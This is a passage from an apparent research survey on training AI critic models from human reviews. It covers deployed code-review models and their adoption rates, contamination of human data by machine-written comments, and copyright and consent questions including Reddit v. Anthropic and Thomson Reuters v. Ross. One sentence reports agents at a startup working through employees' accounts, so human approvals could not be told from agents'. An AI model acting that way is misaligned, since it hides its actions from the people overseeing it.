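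By this measure, at least 85% of preference could be put into words in software, mathematics, journalism and law, compared with 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Individual tasks vary more than these field-wide figures. The criteria failed to capture 28% of the preference in one software task and 26% in one mathematics task. In votes on jokes, criteria such as misdirection captured about 85% of the preference, more than the researchers expected.

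An obvious objection is that the researchers may not have found the right criteria. They used four automatic methods to propose criteria and estimated how much they had missed by a technique that biologists use to count unseen species. If most of the proposals in the last round of a search are repeats, there is probably little left to find. Their estimate of the missing value is

G · μ / (1 − μ),

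where G is the improvement from the last round and μ is the share of proposals in that round that were new. If the last round raised AUC by 0.004 and 20% of its proposals were new, for example, the estimate would be 0.001. It assumes that a search tends to find the most valuable criteria first. For the story votes, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimate that it would level off at 0.668. Better wording of the criteria and stronger judges didn't close the gap either.

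This is good evidence that more criteria of the same kind wouldn't help much, but weaker evidence that the rest of the preference can't be put into words. No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, and an experienced fiction editor might name something that all four methods missed. Two people who read texts from the tasks with large gaps could often say what the texts had in common, such as clear writing, a twist or a new idea, but had more trouble defining those qualities precisely enough for a model to detect them. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the gap to be tacit knowledge, which people use but can't state.

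The gap affects which texts a model chooses. When the criteria and the full model picked different answers to a question on the mathematics site, the asker had accepted the full model's pick 1.4 times as often as the criteria's pick. For citations of academic papers, the ratio was 4.4 to 1. The gaps were largest for community votes and smallest for experts' selections. For example, the criteria predicted editors' best-of lists in fiction as well as the full model did. The gap also tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgement, though the correlation was moderate (0.46 across 28 tasks).

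Training a model only on written critiques has a similar limit. If reviewers reject a paper partly because of something they can't explain, their reviews will mention other faults, and a critic model trained on them will learn about those. In peer review, the criteria captured only 61% of the full model's ability to predict acceptance. Rubric rewards have the same weakness, because a rubric contains only what someone managed to write down.

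The 61% figure may overstate how limited critiques are. The study's criteria had to apply to every text in a task, while a reviewer can make a point specific to one paper, such as that its main experiment repeats a result from a neighbouring field. Thousands of such remarks could teach a model a standard that no single reviewer stated. Spangher and colleagues didn't test how well the reviews themselves predict the decisions.

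Keeping each critique with the decision, score or votes that accompanied it would preserve more of the reviewer's judgement, but it would also bring in whatever else influenced the verdict. Whether a code change is merged depends partly on the maintainers' priorities, and citations partly measure attention. A model that learns from verdicts can therefore learn those influences along with the standards that reviewers can't express.

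## Observation of live code review and peer review

Since 2023, several large companies have given their programmers models that write review comments or act on them. Programmers can ignore these models, so usage records show whether they use the output in their actual work. Public records also give some idea of how much criticism now comes from machines.

### Google's suggested edits

In May 2023, Google announced an early deployment of a model that reads a human reviewer's comment and suggests an edit that would satisfy it, rather than criticising the code itself. The announcement, *Resolving code review comments with ML* (Frömmgen and Kharatyan, 2023), explains that Google fine-tuned the model on past review comments and the edits code authors made in response. On usage, it says only that code authors used the model for a substantial number of comments. The usually quoted figure comes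 from *Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning* (Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues, 2024), which reports that code authors dealt with 7.5% of all reviewers' comments by applying one of the model's edits.

Code authors applied the model's edit for about 7.5% of comments. Most of the other 92.5% weren't rejections, because the authors never opened a full edit for them. The model's confidence was high enough to suggest an edit for 49% of comments, and reviewers let the suggestion through for 33% of comments. Authors opened the full edit for only 10.7% of comments, but they applied about 70% of the edits they opened.

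Google's engineers also found that the code author's response to review comments helped them choose training data. When they kept only comments that the author had accepted at once with a one-click "Done", the model's recall rose by more than 20%. They measured this on stored reviews, not in live use.

Some reviewers in the first trial disliked having a model interpret their comments for the author, partly because they use review to teach new colleagues. Google then began showing reviewers the suggested edit while they typed. Frömmgen and colleagues noticed that reviewers started rewording their comments to get the edit they wanted. These comments were addressed to both the author and the model, so a developer who collects them later can't assume that reviewers wrote them only for colleagues.

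### Atlassian and ByteDance

Atlassian, which makes software for development teams, chose not to train its comment writer on reviewers' comments because its customers worry about what happens to their code. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes comments based on the code change, its description, the related task and Atlassian's review guidelines. A second model removes comments that don't fit the change. A third, much smaller model then removes those unlikely to lead to an edit.

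Only the smallest model learned from review data. Atlassian trained it on more than 50,000 of RovoDev's own comments, each labelled by whether the code changed afterwards. Atlassian describes such a change as a sign that the comment was very likely valuable to the code's author.

Over a year, RovoDev wrote more than 54,000 comments in over 1,900 of the company's repositories. Programmers changed the code after 38.7% of them, compared with 44.5% of human comments. The gap is small for a system that nobody had trained to imitate reviewers, though the filter had selected comments that were likely to lead to code changes. The number of comments written by people fell by 35.6%, which saves reviewers' time but leaves the company with fewer new human critiques. Those critiques may also differ from earlier ones if people leave routine faults to RovoDev.

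ByteDance trained models on comments from its own code reviews, after changing them a good deal. In *BitsAI-CR*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2025) started with 120,000 comments, some written by people and some by static analysis tools, which check code against fixed rules. A language model removed conversation, kept the human comments that matched a list of review rules, and expanded short remarks into full explanations with suggested fixes. The engineers then trained one model to find faults and another to reject mistaken findings.

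They also tested how much the choice of training data mattered, which few accounts of deployed systems do. They trained one version on randomly chosen human comments and another on the same amount of data built around the rules. On 1,397 stored examples, 16.8% of the first version's comments were correct, compared with 57.0% of the second's and 7.7% of the untrained model's, so even the random comments seem to have helped.

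This difference probably overstates the benefit for ordinary reviewing. The test examples came from the same list of rules as the better training set, and ByteDance's own model judged the answers. The two training sets also differed in several ways, since one had been sorted, reworded and combined with static analysis output.

ByteDance counted how often programmers later changed a line that its live system had flagged. For Go code the rate reached 26.7%, while the rate for human reviewers' comments varied between 35% and 46%. Comparing ByteDance's rate with Atlassian's result can't show whether ByteDance's training helped, because the companies used different models, code and definitions.

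ByteDance's weekly figures are more informative about adoption. For the first ten weeks, the share of correct comments rose, but the share followed by a change in Go code stayed at around 15%. Adoption increased later, partly because the engineers removed rules whose comments programmers tended to ignore. One programmer disliked a comment that objected to an unexplained number, 100, in the code. The comment was correct under the usual Go conventions, but the programmer evidently didn't care. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a flagged line can change for a reason unrelated to the comment.

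### Open-source programmers' responses

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. They counted a suggestion that included replacement code as adopted if the programmer changed the line to something closer to the suggested code than to the original, and the project merged and kept the change. Programmers adopted 56.5% of the 25,673 such suggestions from humans and 16.6% of the 88,011 from AI agents.

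The comparison isn't exact, because people wrote replacement code in only 21% of the conversations they started, presumably when they had a definite fix in mind, while agents did so in 57%. But the 40-percentage-point gap is large, and it was nearly as wide for defects alone (37 points).

Programmers adopted human suggestions most often, 76% of the time, when the suggestions passed on knowledge of the project, such as a renamed class or a local convention. Agents rarely made such suggestions, which depend on context that the code change alone doesn't contain.

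Zhong and colleagues then examined 383 unadopted agent suggestions that had received a reply.

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The suggestion was wrong or would break the code | 28.7% |
| Someone fixed the problem differently | 24.0% |
| The change was unnecessary or already made | 16.4% |
| Someone said it was fixed, but no matching change exists | 11.2% |
| The programmer preferred another design or style | 10.2% |
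| Put off until later, or unclear | 9.5% |

In about a quarter of these cases, the agent had pointed to something that somebody thought worth fixing, but a developer who used adoption as a label would mark the comment as a failure. The sample also leaves out conversations that ended without a reply, which were more than 85% of those that agents started.

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, July 2026) seems to contradict these low rates. It covers 54,713 agent comments in 341 Python projects, and reports that programmers marked the discussion as resolved for 72.9% of comments by GitHub's Copilot, 67.2% of those by Cursor and 54.8% of those by OpenAI's Codex. But people mark discussions as resolved both after fixing a problem and to clear away a comment they have decided to ignore. They also accept some comments without marking them as resolved, as programmers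 had done with 114 of 470 unresolved comments that had received replies.

The most common response to the other 356 comments, given in 112 cases, was that the programmer had written the code that way on purpose. In 64 of those cases, the reason was a feature of the project that the agent apparently didn't know about. Another 67 comments were wrong. The paper's title comes from a programmer's reply to a comment they considered worthless.

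The four measures differ too much to rank the systems.

| Source | What counts as success | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tantithamthavorn and colleagues | Code changed after the comment | 38.7% | 44.5% |
| Sun and colleagues (Go) | A flagged line later changed | 26.7% | 35–46% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Suggested code adopted and merged | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Discussion marked as resolved | 71.4% | Not measured |

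Where a figure for human comments is available, it is higher, which is reasonable evidence that programmers act on human comments more often. Some of the difference may be politeness, since it is more awkward to ignore a colleague who is waiting for an answer than to ignore a bot. None of the measures shows whether the advice was right, because programmers can accept bad suggestions. Zhong and colleagues found that adopted agent suggestions made code slightly longer and more complex on average than adopted human ones did.

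Machine review doesn't always reduce the work left for people. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) estimates that maintainers dealt with about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests after their projects adopted Copilot's reviewer. At Atlassian, people wrote fewer comments, so machine review's effect on the supply of human criticism probably depends on the setting.

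### Who writes code review comments now

Two studies of public GitHub data give very different impressions of how common machine reviewers are. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, August 2026) identified 2.83 million pull requests written by AI agents and found an AI review on 8.8% of them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) found that agents wrote 71.6% of the review comments on agents' pull requests.

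The first figure is a share of pull requests, most of which may have received no review from anyone. The second is a share of comments, which matters more to someone collecting review comments. Duma and colleagues also looked only at projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), where they found that about 35% of agents' pull requests had at least one AI review.

In projects with both human-written and agent-written pull requests, agents wrote 55.9% of the review comments even on the human-written ones. Of the human comments on agents' pull requests, about 28% were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, and another 7% were commands to other automated tools. The remaining, ordinary human comments made up only 18% of all comments on agents' pull requests.

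Human reviewers may also be giving code less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) covers more than 2,000 repositories for AI research and development. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of human review comments per thousand lines of submitted code fell, whether or not the code showed signs of AI use. Regular contributors submitted far more code over the same period, so the total number of comments may not have fallen.

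All these counts depend on recognising machine-generated work. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb look for accounts that belong to AI products and for standard text that the products add to their work, and treat their totals as minimums. Zhong and colleagues note that they count a comment as human if a person copied it from a chatbot.

### Peer reviews and forum answers

The best-known estimate of AI use in peer review is for ICLR 2026. *Nature* reported in November 2025 that AI had written 21% of the conference's reviews in full, and that more than half showed some sign of AI use. The numbers came from Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and had run it on about 75,800 reviews. The news report and the company's own analysis are therefore not independent evidence.

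To estimate its detector's error rate, Pangram ran it on reviews from ICLR 2022, which people wrote before ChatGPT existed. The company reported that the detector wrongly labelled about one in 1,000 of them as lightly edited by AI, and none as fully AI-written. Even if it wrongly labelled one human review in 1,000 as fully AI-written, that would explain only about 76 of the roughly 15,900 reviews it flagged. False alarms are therefore unlikely to account for much of the 21%, unless human reviewers have since begun to write more like chatbots. But the company was testing its own product, and the check did not measure how many AI-written reviews the detector missed.

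The label also covers different kinds of reviewer. One may have uploaded the paper to a chatbot and submitted its output, while another may have read the paper closely and asked the chatbot to turn rough notes into paragraphs. The second review contains a person's judgement of the paper, but a text detector may be unable to tell the two reviews apart.

Measurements for forums are older and less complete. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) ran a detector on social media posts. The share of Quora posts it flagged as AI-generated rose from about 2% in January 2022 to 39% in October 2024, while the share on Reddit rose only from 1.3% to 2.5%. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the early figures are probably mostly false alarms, and Reddit's small rise is hard to interpret. The study doesn't cover Stack Exchange, which was the most useful forum in the experiments by Wang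 and colleagues. Text detectors also can't check votes, which contain no text.

### When a critic agrees with the data

A developer who trains on recent comments labelled as human may be training partly on the output of older models. The new critic could learn to comment as they do, pairing a fault with a fix and seldom asking a question. In the data from Zhong and colleagues, 88% of agents' comments on human-written code stated a weakness and a correction without a question, compared with 31% of people's comments.

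Machine-written comments also distort tests. Suppose that a machine wrote a share m of the reference comments. A critic matches those at a rate a_M and human ones at a rate a_H. Its overall agreement with the data is

agreement = m · a_M + (1 − m) · a_H.

If a critic matches 60% of machine-written comments and 20% of human ones (both rates are invented), the same critic's agreement with the references is 32% when machines wrote 30% of them and 44% when machines wrote 60%. A worse critic can even score higher. If a new version matches 75% of machine comments but only 15% of human ones, its agreement when machines wrote 30% of the references is 33%, one point above the old version's.

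GPT-5.2's results in the study by Kim and colleagues suggest that machine-written criticism isn't necessarily bad to learn from. But a developer who wants it can generate it with a current model and record its source. When machine-written comments are falsely labeled as human, the developer unknowingly loses the main advantage of human comments, which is that their errors differ from a model's.

Even when a machine writes the critique, a person's response can add human knowledge. For example, a programmer might reject an agent's suggestion because the project needs the existing design. Atlassian's filter uses this kind of information. This works only while people write the responses, and agents already resolve some review comments themselves, about 3% in the data from Cynthia and colleagues.

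### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to use only text from before a certain date. A cut-off at the end of November 2022 would exclude nearly everything written with ChatGPT. It would also exclude every review of later papers and programming tools, including the ICLR 2024 reviews, written in late 2023, that Wu and colleagues used for RbtAct. Nearly all criticism of code written by agents would be excluded too, and a new critic will probably have to review such code.

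A later cut-off, in early 2025, would keep more data and still avoid most cases of recognisable agents reviewing other agents' code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found only 97 agent-written pull requests with an AI review in their data up to March 2025, compared with more than 80,000 in the third quarter of that year. The cut-off wouldn't exclude comments that people had pasted from chatbots, and the study has no figures for AI reviews of human-written code.

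Developers can use account names and other metadata to filter recent text instead of discarding it. Removing known bot accounts takes little effort and makes few mistakes, but it isn't enough. From reviews of human-written pull requests alone, Duma and colleagues removed 539 comments by automated accounts that their source had labelled as human. They found these accounts by searching for bot-like names and checking each one by hand. To be safe, they also dropped the projects where those accounts were active, which must have removed some human comments too.

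That search can't detect an agent that uses a person's account. *Who Approved This?* (October 2026) describes a financial technology startup where agents worked through employees' accounts, so a human name on an approval didn't show that a human had given it. Names would help little in peer review, because ICLR's reviewers are anonymous to the public, although an incident on OpenReview, the site that hosts the reviews, exposed identities.

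Detectors look at the text instead, and how well they clean a dataset depends on how much of it machines wrote. Suppose a detector misses 10% of machine-written comments and wrongly removes 1% of human ones. If machines wrote 40% of the original comments, they wrote about 6% of those that remain. If machines wrote 72%, close to their share of comments on agents' pull requests, they wrote about 21% of those that remain. These error rates are invented, and they may be optimistic for code review, because many comments are only a few words long and, like "Why is this needed", contain almost no evidence of who wrote them. A detector may also remove careful reviews by people who used a model to correct their English, which would make the remaining sample less varied.

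The last option is to ask people whether they used AI. ICLR and some software projects require them to disclose it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of GitHub's 1,000 most-starred repositories. About half of those policies required disclosure, so roughly 6% of the 1,000 repositories had such a rule.

People don't always disclose AI use when they are supposed to. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that only 13.9% of the pull requests it examined disclosed AI use from the start, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. Maintainers had already singled out these pull requests as poor AI work, so the rate for careful contributors could be much higher. The study also covered code submissions, not reviews. Still, reviewers who expect disapproval have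 a reason not to disclose AI use, and a dataset that relies on disclosure would label their machine-written text as human.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose that review tools automatically record the product, the model version and the extent of human involvement. This would take reviewers little effort, but it wouldn't detect text pasted from another window or repair existing records.

A developer with a large collection of critiques that people may not have written could still train on it and pay for a small, supervised set of human critiques to use as the test. At the $23 per example that Chen and colleagues paid, 500 examples would cost $11,500. The training data would still contain the older models' habits, but the critic could no longer raise its score by matching machine-written references.

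## Licences, consent and court rulings

Annotators who write critiques for pay normally agree in advance that someone else will use them, but most people whose critiques end up in a found collection never did. A developer who wants to train on their text needs to check separately who owns it, what licence or platform terms cover it, what the writer agreed to, and whether anyone could identify the writer.

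The code review comment "same problem here, see what we agreed for the parser" is probably too short for copyright to protect, so its ownership hardly matters. But if the two programmers work on a company's private server, a contract may forbid copying it, and the reviewer's name appears next to it. Copyright almost certainly protects a two-page peer review on a public website, but anyone can read it and the reviewer is anonymous.

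The court cases below are all American. US copyright law protects original expression, but not facts, ideas or very short phrases. It also allows some copying without permission as fair use, which depends on the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of the work is copied, and the effect on the work's market.

### Comments on open-source code

A reviewer who comments on a change on GitHub usually owns the copyright in the comment, or their employer does if reviewing is part of the job. Most well-known open-source projects have a licence that lets anyone reuse the code, but that licence does not necessarily cover the discussion.

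A software project's licence probably doesn't cover the review comments on its code. The popular MIT licence, for example, applies to the software and its documentation files, which don't include review comments. Someone who clones a repository, which means copying it with its history, gets the code and the programmers' notes on each saved change, but not the review comments, because GitHub stores those separately.

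GitHub's terms of service leave it unclear whether a repository's licence covers review comments. A user who adds content to a repository that has a licence notice licenses that content on the same terms. This clearly applies to code changes. It may also apply to a remark about someone else's change, but the terms also describe comments as content that users post for others to view, and permission to view is much narrower. GitHub also lets a reviewer write replacement lines in a comment, which the code's author can accept with a click. Once accepted, those lines are part of the licensed code.

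A training example that pairs a diff with a comment can contain text under two sets of terms. Even if the project's licence covers both, it may have conditions. The MIT licence, for example, requires copies to include the copyright notice, which a developer can easily lose when cutting a repository into thousands of small examples.

Removing usernames does little to hide who wrote a public comment, since searching for its exact words often leads back to the original page. For private code, the customer's contract probably matters more than copyright, and customers' worries alone can rule out training, as they did at Atlassian.

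### Stack Exchange's attribution and share-alike licence

Stack Exchange's position is much clearer, because its users license their posts under a Creative Commons licence called CC BY-SA. It allows anyone to copy and adapt the posts, even commercially, on two main conditions. They must credit the author, and they must put any adapted version they share under the same licence, a requirement known as share-alike.

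Both conditions are easy to meet for a published dataset. Each answer can include its author's name and a link, and the whole dataset can have the same licence. The conditions are harder to meet for a trained model, because training adjusts billions of numbers in response to millions of posts, and nobody can say which authors deserve credit for a particular output. The developer could publish a list of every contributor, but a list of millions of names is probably not the credit those authors had in mind.

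Share-alike is the more serious problem for a company. The condition affects a model only if the model counts as an adapted version of the posts it learned from, in which case anyone who distributes it might have to let others copy and modify it under the same licence. Courts haven't settled whether a model counts as an adapted version. A developer can also argue that none of the licence's conditions apply, because a Creative Commons licence only matters where someone would otherwise need permission to use the work, and fair use doesn't require permission.

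Since 2024, Stack Exchange has required people who download the official copy of its data to confirm that they won't use it to train large language models. This is a promise to the company, not a condition set by the people who wrote the answers. Someone who got the same posts from an older copy would not have made that promise, but would still have to follow the licence.

A vote total is a fact rather than a piece of writing, but training a reward model on votes still involves copying people's text, because each preference pair contains two answers as well as the label.

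### Reddit's cases against Anthropic, SerpApi and Perplexity

Reddit's users also keep the copyright in their posts, but they give Reddit a broad, non-exclusive licence rather than licensing the posts to the public. Under US law, a company with only a non-exclusive licence can't sue others for copyright infringement, which helps to explain why Reddit has relied on other kinds of claim.

In June 2025, Reddit sued Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in a California state court. It alleged that Anthropic's bots had copied posts to train Claude. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, lists the claims:

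- breach of Reddit's user agreement
- unjust enrichment
- trespass to chattels, which here means interfering with Reddit's servers
- interference with Reddit's contracts with its users
- unfair competition

Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really a copyright case. Federal copyright law overrides a state claim if the claim concerns the kind of work that copyright covers and protects a right equivalent to one that copyright grants. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* quotes Anthropic as writing that "mere labels" could not change what the suit was about. Reddit replied that each of its claims required something that a copyright claim doesn't, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Insists Anthropic AI-Scraping Suit Isn't A Copyright Case* (2025).

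Judge Trina Thompson sided with Reddit and returned its case against Anthropic to state court in an order entered on March 30, 2026. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026), she agreed with Anthropic that Reddit's posts are the kind of work that copyright covers. But she found that Reddit's claims were about other things, including how Anthropic got access, the load on the servers, and Reddit's privacy promises to users.

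The order decides only which court hears the case. Thompson wrote that the user agreement binds Anthropic, which is easy to misread as a finding based on evidence. Rijo points out that such statements rest on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic hasn't yet had to answer. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer called the contract "an allegation of a bargain", but agreed that Reddit's terms allow bots to visit the site and prohibit them from scraping it.

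The choice of court matters because fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, not to breach of contract. A developer could be allowed to train on a text under copyright law and still owe damages for how it obtained the text. One lawyer told Bloomberg Law that Reddit wanted to avoid copyright claims because they are harder to prove.

A good argument against letting Reddit's approach succeed is that Reddit doesn't own the posts, so a contract controlling who may copy them would give it much of a copyright owner's power without copyright's limits. In 2024, another federal judge in the same district accepted a similar argument in a lawsuit by X, formerly Twitter, against the data-collection company Bright Data. Reddit's best answer is that some of its claims aren't about controlling text. A site has to pay for the servers that bots use, and a user who deletes a post has reason to expect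 it to disappear. These points seem strongest for the trespass and privacy claims, and weakest where the only harm is that Anthropic has a copy.

Reddit's other case concerns posts copied from Google's search results instead of from Reddit itself. Reddit sued the search company Perplexity and several data collectors, including SerpApi, and accused them of getting around Google's defences against automated copying. Perplexity has replied publicly that it doesn't train models on Reddit's posts, but summarises and cites them. A federal judge has allowed the claims against Perplexity and SerpApi to go ahead, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (August 3, 2026). This ruling too lets Reddit argue its case without deciding whether it is right. If Reddit wins, taking forum posts from a third party's pages would no longer be a safe way to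 avoid a site's terms.

None of these cases is about what the users want. A developer can resolve the contractual issue by buying access from Reddit, but a person who corrected a stranger's answer in 2015 has no say in the sale beyond having accepted the user agreement.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The most important ruling so far on training with expert notes concerns headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters editors write for the company's legal database, Westlaw. Headnotes are expert commentary written for professional readers, though they aren't critiques, and another company used them as training material.

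Headnotes also avoid the main weakness of found critiques, which is that they rely on context the reader may not have. Thomson Reuters tells its editors that each headnote must make sense to a reader who hasn't seen the court's opinion. A comment like "Same problem here" would not meet that requirement.

Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that answered plain-language legal questions with passages from court opinions. It hired a contractor, LegalEase, to produce about 25,000 training memos, each containing a legal question and four to six passages labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The memo writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross therefore based its questions on the words of Westlaw's editors and took its labels largely from their judgement.

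Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed its service in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, first declined to decide the fair use question without a trial. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (Sag, 2025) describes how he changed his mind in February 2025 and ruled for Thomson Reuters. The ruling covered 2,243 headnotes. Bibas compared Ross's questions with the headnotes and the original opinions, and counted a headnote only if the question closely resembled it and differed so much from the opinion that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

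The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling on September 29, 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross had not made fair use of them. This was the first decision by a US appeals court on fair use in AI training.

*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the court applied each part of the fair use test. Ross argued that its purpose was new because its customers never saw a headnote. The court replied that Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a product that does the same thing. The headnotes were published and largely factual, which helped Ross slightly. Ross also said it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, or about 22,000, so the figure must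 cover all the headnotes in dispute and not just the 2,243. The court answered that Ross had needed none of them, since it could have written its questions from around ten million free court opinions. On market harm, Ross had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

Brinsa's account includes a line that could count against developers who collect found critiques: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." Developers often collect these critiques because they are cheap, and a court might see that as mere ease. But Ross had a free substitute for what it copied, while a developer who wants reviews by people who know the code has none.

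#### What the ruling leaves open

The court didn't decide whether training a generative model is fair use. Montgomery-Reeves notes that Ross's system could only return passages from existing opinions and created no new expression. The court also left open whether copyright protects a headnote that repeats a judge's words exactly. Its decision binds only the federal trial courts in its own region, which doesn't include California or New York, where many of the large cases against AI companies are.

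Before the hearing, Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that headnotes are less creative than the works in those cases, and that Ross competed more directly with the owner. The first difference makes the ruling more worrying for other developers, because copying less creative work is usually easier to defend, while the second makes it less worrying. Commentators have split predictably over the ruling. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), whose title states its conclusion, was written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. In Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen argues that the court got merger wrong. Merger is the rule that copyright doesn't protect the wording of an idea that can be expressed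 in only a few ways, because protecting the wording would amount to owning the idea.

Merger could matter a lot for code review. There are few ways to write "return an error here instead of an empty list", so many single comments may have little or no copyright protection even if a court applies merger narrowly. A long peer review selects and orders its own objections, so its case for protection is much closer to a headnote's, or well beyond it.

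The ruling also bears on reward models. A model trained on forum answers isn't legally safe just because it produces only a score and never anyone's words. Ross's customers never saw the headnotes either, and Ross still lost. The court focused on the purpose of the finished product. A critic model trained on code reviews to write code reviews has much the same purpose as its training data, which counts against it. However, volunteer reviewers don't sell their reviews, so the model takes no customers from them. A company that sells its review comments would have a much stronger complaint.

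Hiring someone else to prepare the data is no obvious protection. On appeal, Ross didn't dispute that it was responsible for its contractor's copying.

### Donated peer reviews

Computational linguists have tried to avoid these disputes by asking for consent first. ACL Rolling Review (ARR), which handles peer review for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), invites reviewers and authors to donate reviews to a public dataset. *Donation-based Peer Review Data Collection at ARR* (Dycke, Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2023) describes the original rule as "yes-yes-yes". A review could be included only if the reviewer agreed, the conference accepted the paper, and the authors then agreed too. A reviewer who did not sign was treated as having refused.

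ARR changed the scheme in April 2024, according to ACL Rolling Review's *Data Collection Protocol for ARR-DC*.

| | Before April 2024 | Since April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| When authors decide | After their paper's acceptance | At submission, with the option to change their minds during review |
| Which papers qualify | Accepted papers only | Any paper |
| Release of reviews of papers not accepted | Never | Two years after submission |
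| How long a reviewer's permission lasts | One review cycle | One cycle, or all future cycles until withdrawn |
| Withdrawal | No legal right, though ARR would try in exceptional cases | ARR makes a reasonable effort to allow it at any time |

A further change took effect with the May 2026 cycle. ACL Rolling Review's *Update to ARR Data Collection License Agreements* (2026) lists what donors may now be giving, including reviews and scores from before and after the authors' reply, and problems that authors have flagged in a review. This is valuable training data. A score raised after the reply suggests that the reply answered the objection. The authors' flags need more care, since Goldberg and colleagues found that authors rate favourable reviews more highly.

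The right to withdraw a review is limited. Dycke and colleagues admit that they can't remove a review from copies and modified versions that other people have already made. It is even harder to withdraw a review from a model that has trained on it.

#### Did earlier collections lack consent?

Dycke and colleagues write that older reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, which researchers have reused for years, lack explicit consent and clear licences, and that this legally and ethically prohibits their reuse for research. If they are right, the problem extends to most of the experiments that trained models on peer reviews, because those experiments relied on ICLR data.

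The claim about consent is largely convincing. ICLR's reviewers know that their reviews will be public on OpenReview, but they accept publication as a condition of reviewing. Dycke and colleagues want consent to be a separate choice, so that a reviewer can refuse and still take part. A platform's terms of service can't provide that choice, however carefully they are drafted.

Whether the claim about licences holds depends on the date. OpenReview's pages for recent ICLR papers are labelled CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that allows any reuse, including commercial reuse, if the user gives credit. That is much clearer than the situation the three researchers described in 2023. But as with a licence on a GitHub repository, the label on a paper doesn't necessarily cover what other people wrote underneath it. A developer should check the licence recorded for the review itself and the terms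 in force when the reviewer posted it, because later terms don't automatically license older reviews.

Saying that the lack of a licence "prohibits" use is too strong, because ordinary copyright law then applies, including fair use in the United States and exceptions for text and data mining in the European Union. Dycke and colleagues also say that EU data protection law requires explicit consent, but consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data under that law. Their scheme is better described as good practice than as the only lawful option.

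### Who says yes

Asking permission changes what is in the dataset, because the people who agree aren't a random sample. The size of the effect depends on how the separate decisions combine. For any type of review,

number in the dataset = number written × share that reviewers donate × share on eligible papers × share that authors donate.

As an invented example, suppose reviewers write 300 harsh reviews and 700 favourable ones, and donate 40% of each. Conferences accept the papers behind 10% of the donated harsh reviews and 40% of the donated favourable ones. Authors then agree to release 30% of the harsh reviews and 60% of the favourable ones. Under the original rule, which required papers to be accepted, the dataset would contain about 4 harsh reviews and 67 favourable ones, reducing the harsh share from 30% to 5%. Under the current rule, which doesn't require acceptance, it would contain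 36 harsh reviews and 168 favourable ones, or 18% harsh. Dropping the acceptance requirement removes much of the distortion in this example, but a good deal remains because authors release favourable reviews more often than harsh ones.

A model trained on the smaller dataset could underestimate how common serious objections are. It would also be trained on few examples of the fatal flaws that lead to rejection.

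Under the current rule, reviews of rejected papers stay confidential for two years. A copy of the dataset downloaded in December 2026 will therefore contain no reviews of rejected papers submitted after December 2024, but it will contain reviews of accepted papers from the same period. A developer who kept only the newest reviews would bring back the bias towards accepted papers that the 2024 change was reducing.

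Dycke and colleagues foresaw the general problem and used a protected set of donated reviews, including those the later steps excluded, to study bias in the public set. Comparing the two sets can show how the acceptance rule and the authors' choices affected the public set. It can't show how donors differ from reviewers who never donated, because neither set contains the non-donors' reviews. That would require at least the scores from the missing reviews, and ARR's early attempt to collect scores alone stopped because so few people took part.

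Letting reviewers choose which reviews to donate may help a developer who wants good examples for a model to imitate, since people are probably more willing to donate reviews they took trouble over. This selection is a bigger problem for a test set meant to compare a model with ordinary reviewers. It also doesn't guarantee that the donor wrote the text, since a reviewer can sign a licence for a review that a chatbot produced.

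### When anonymity fails

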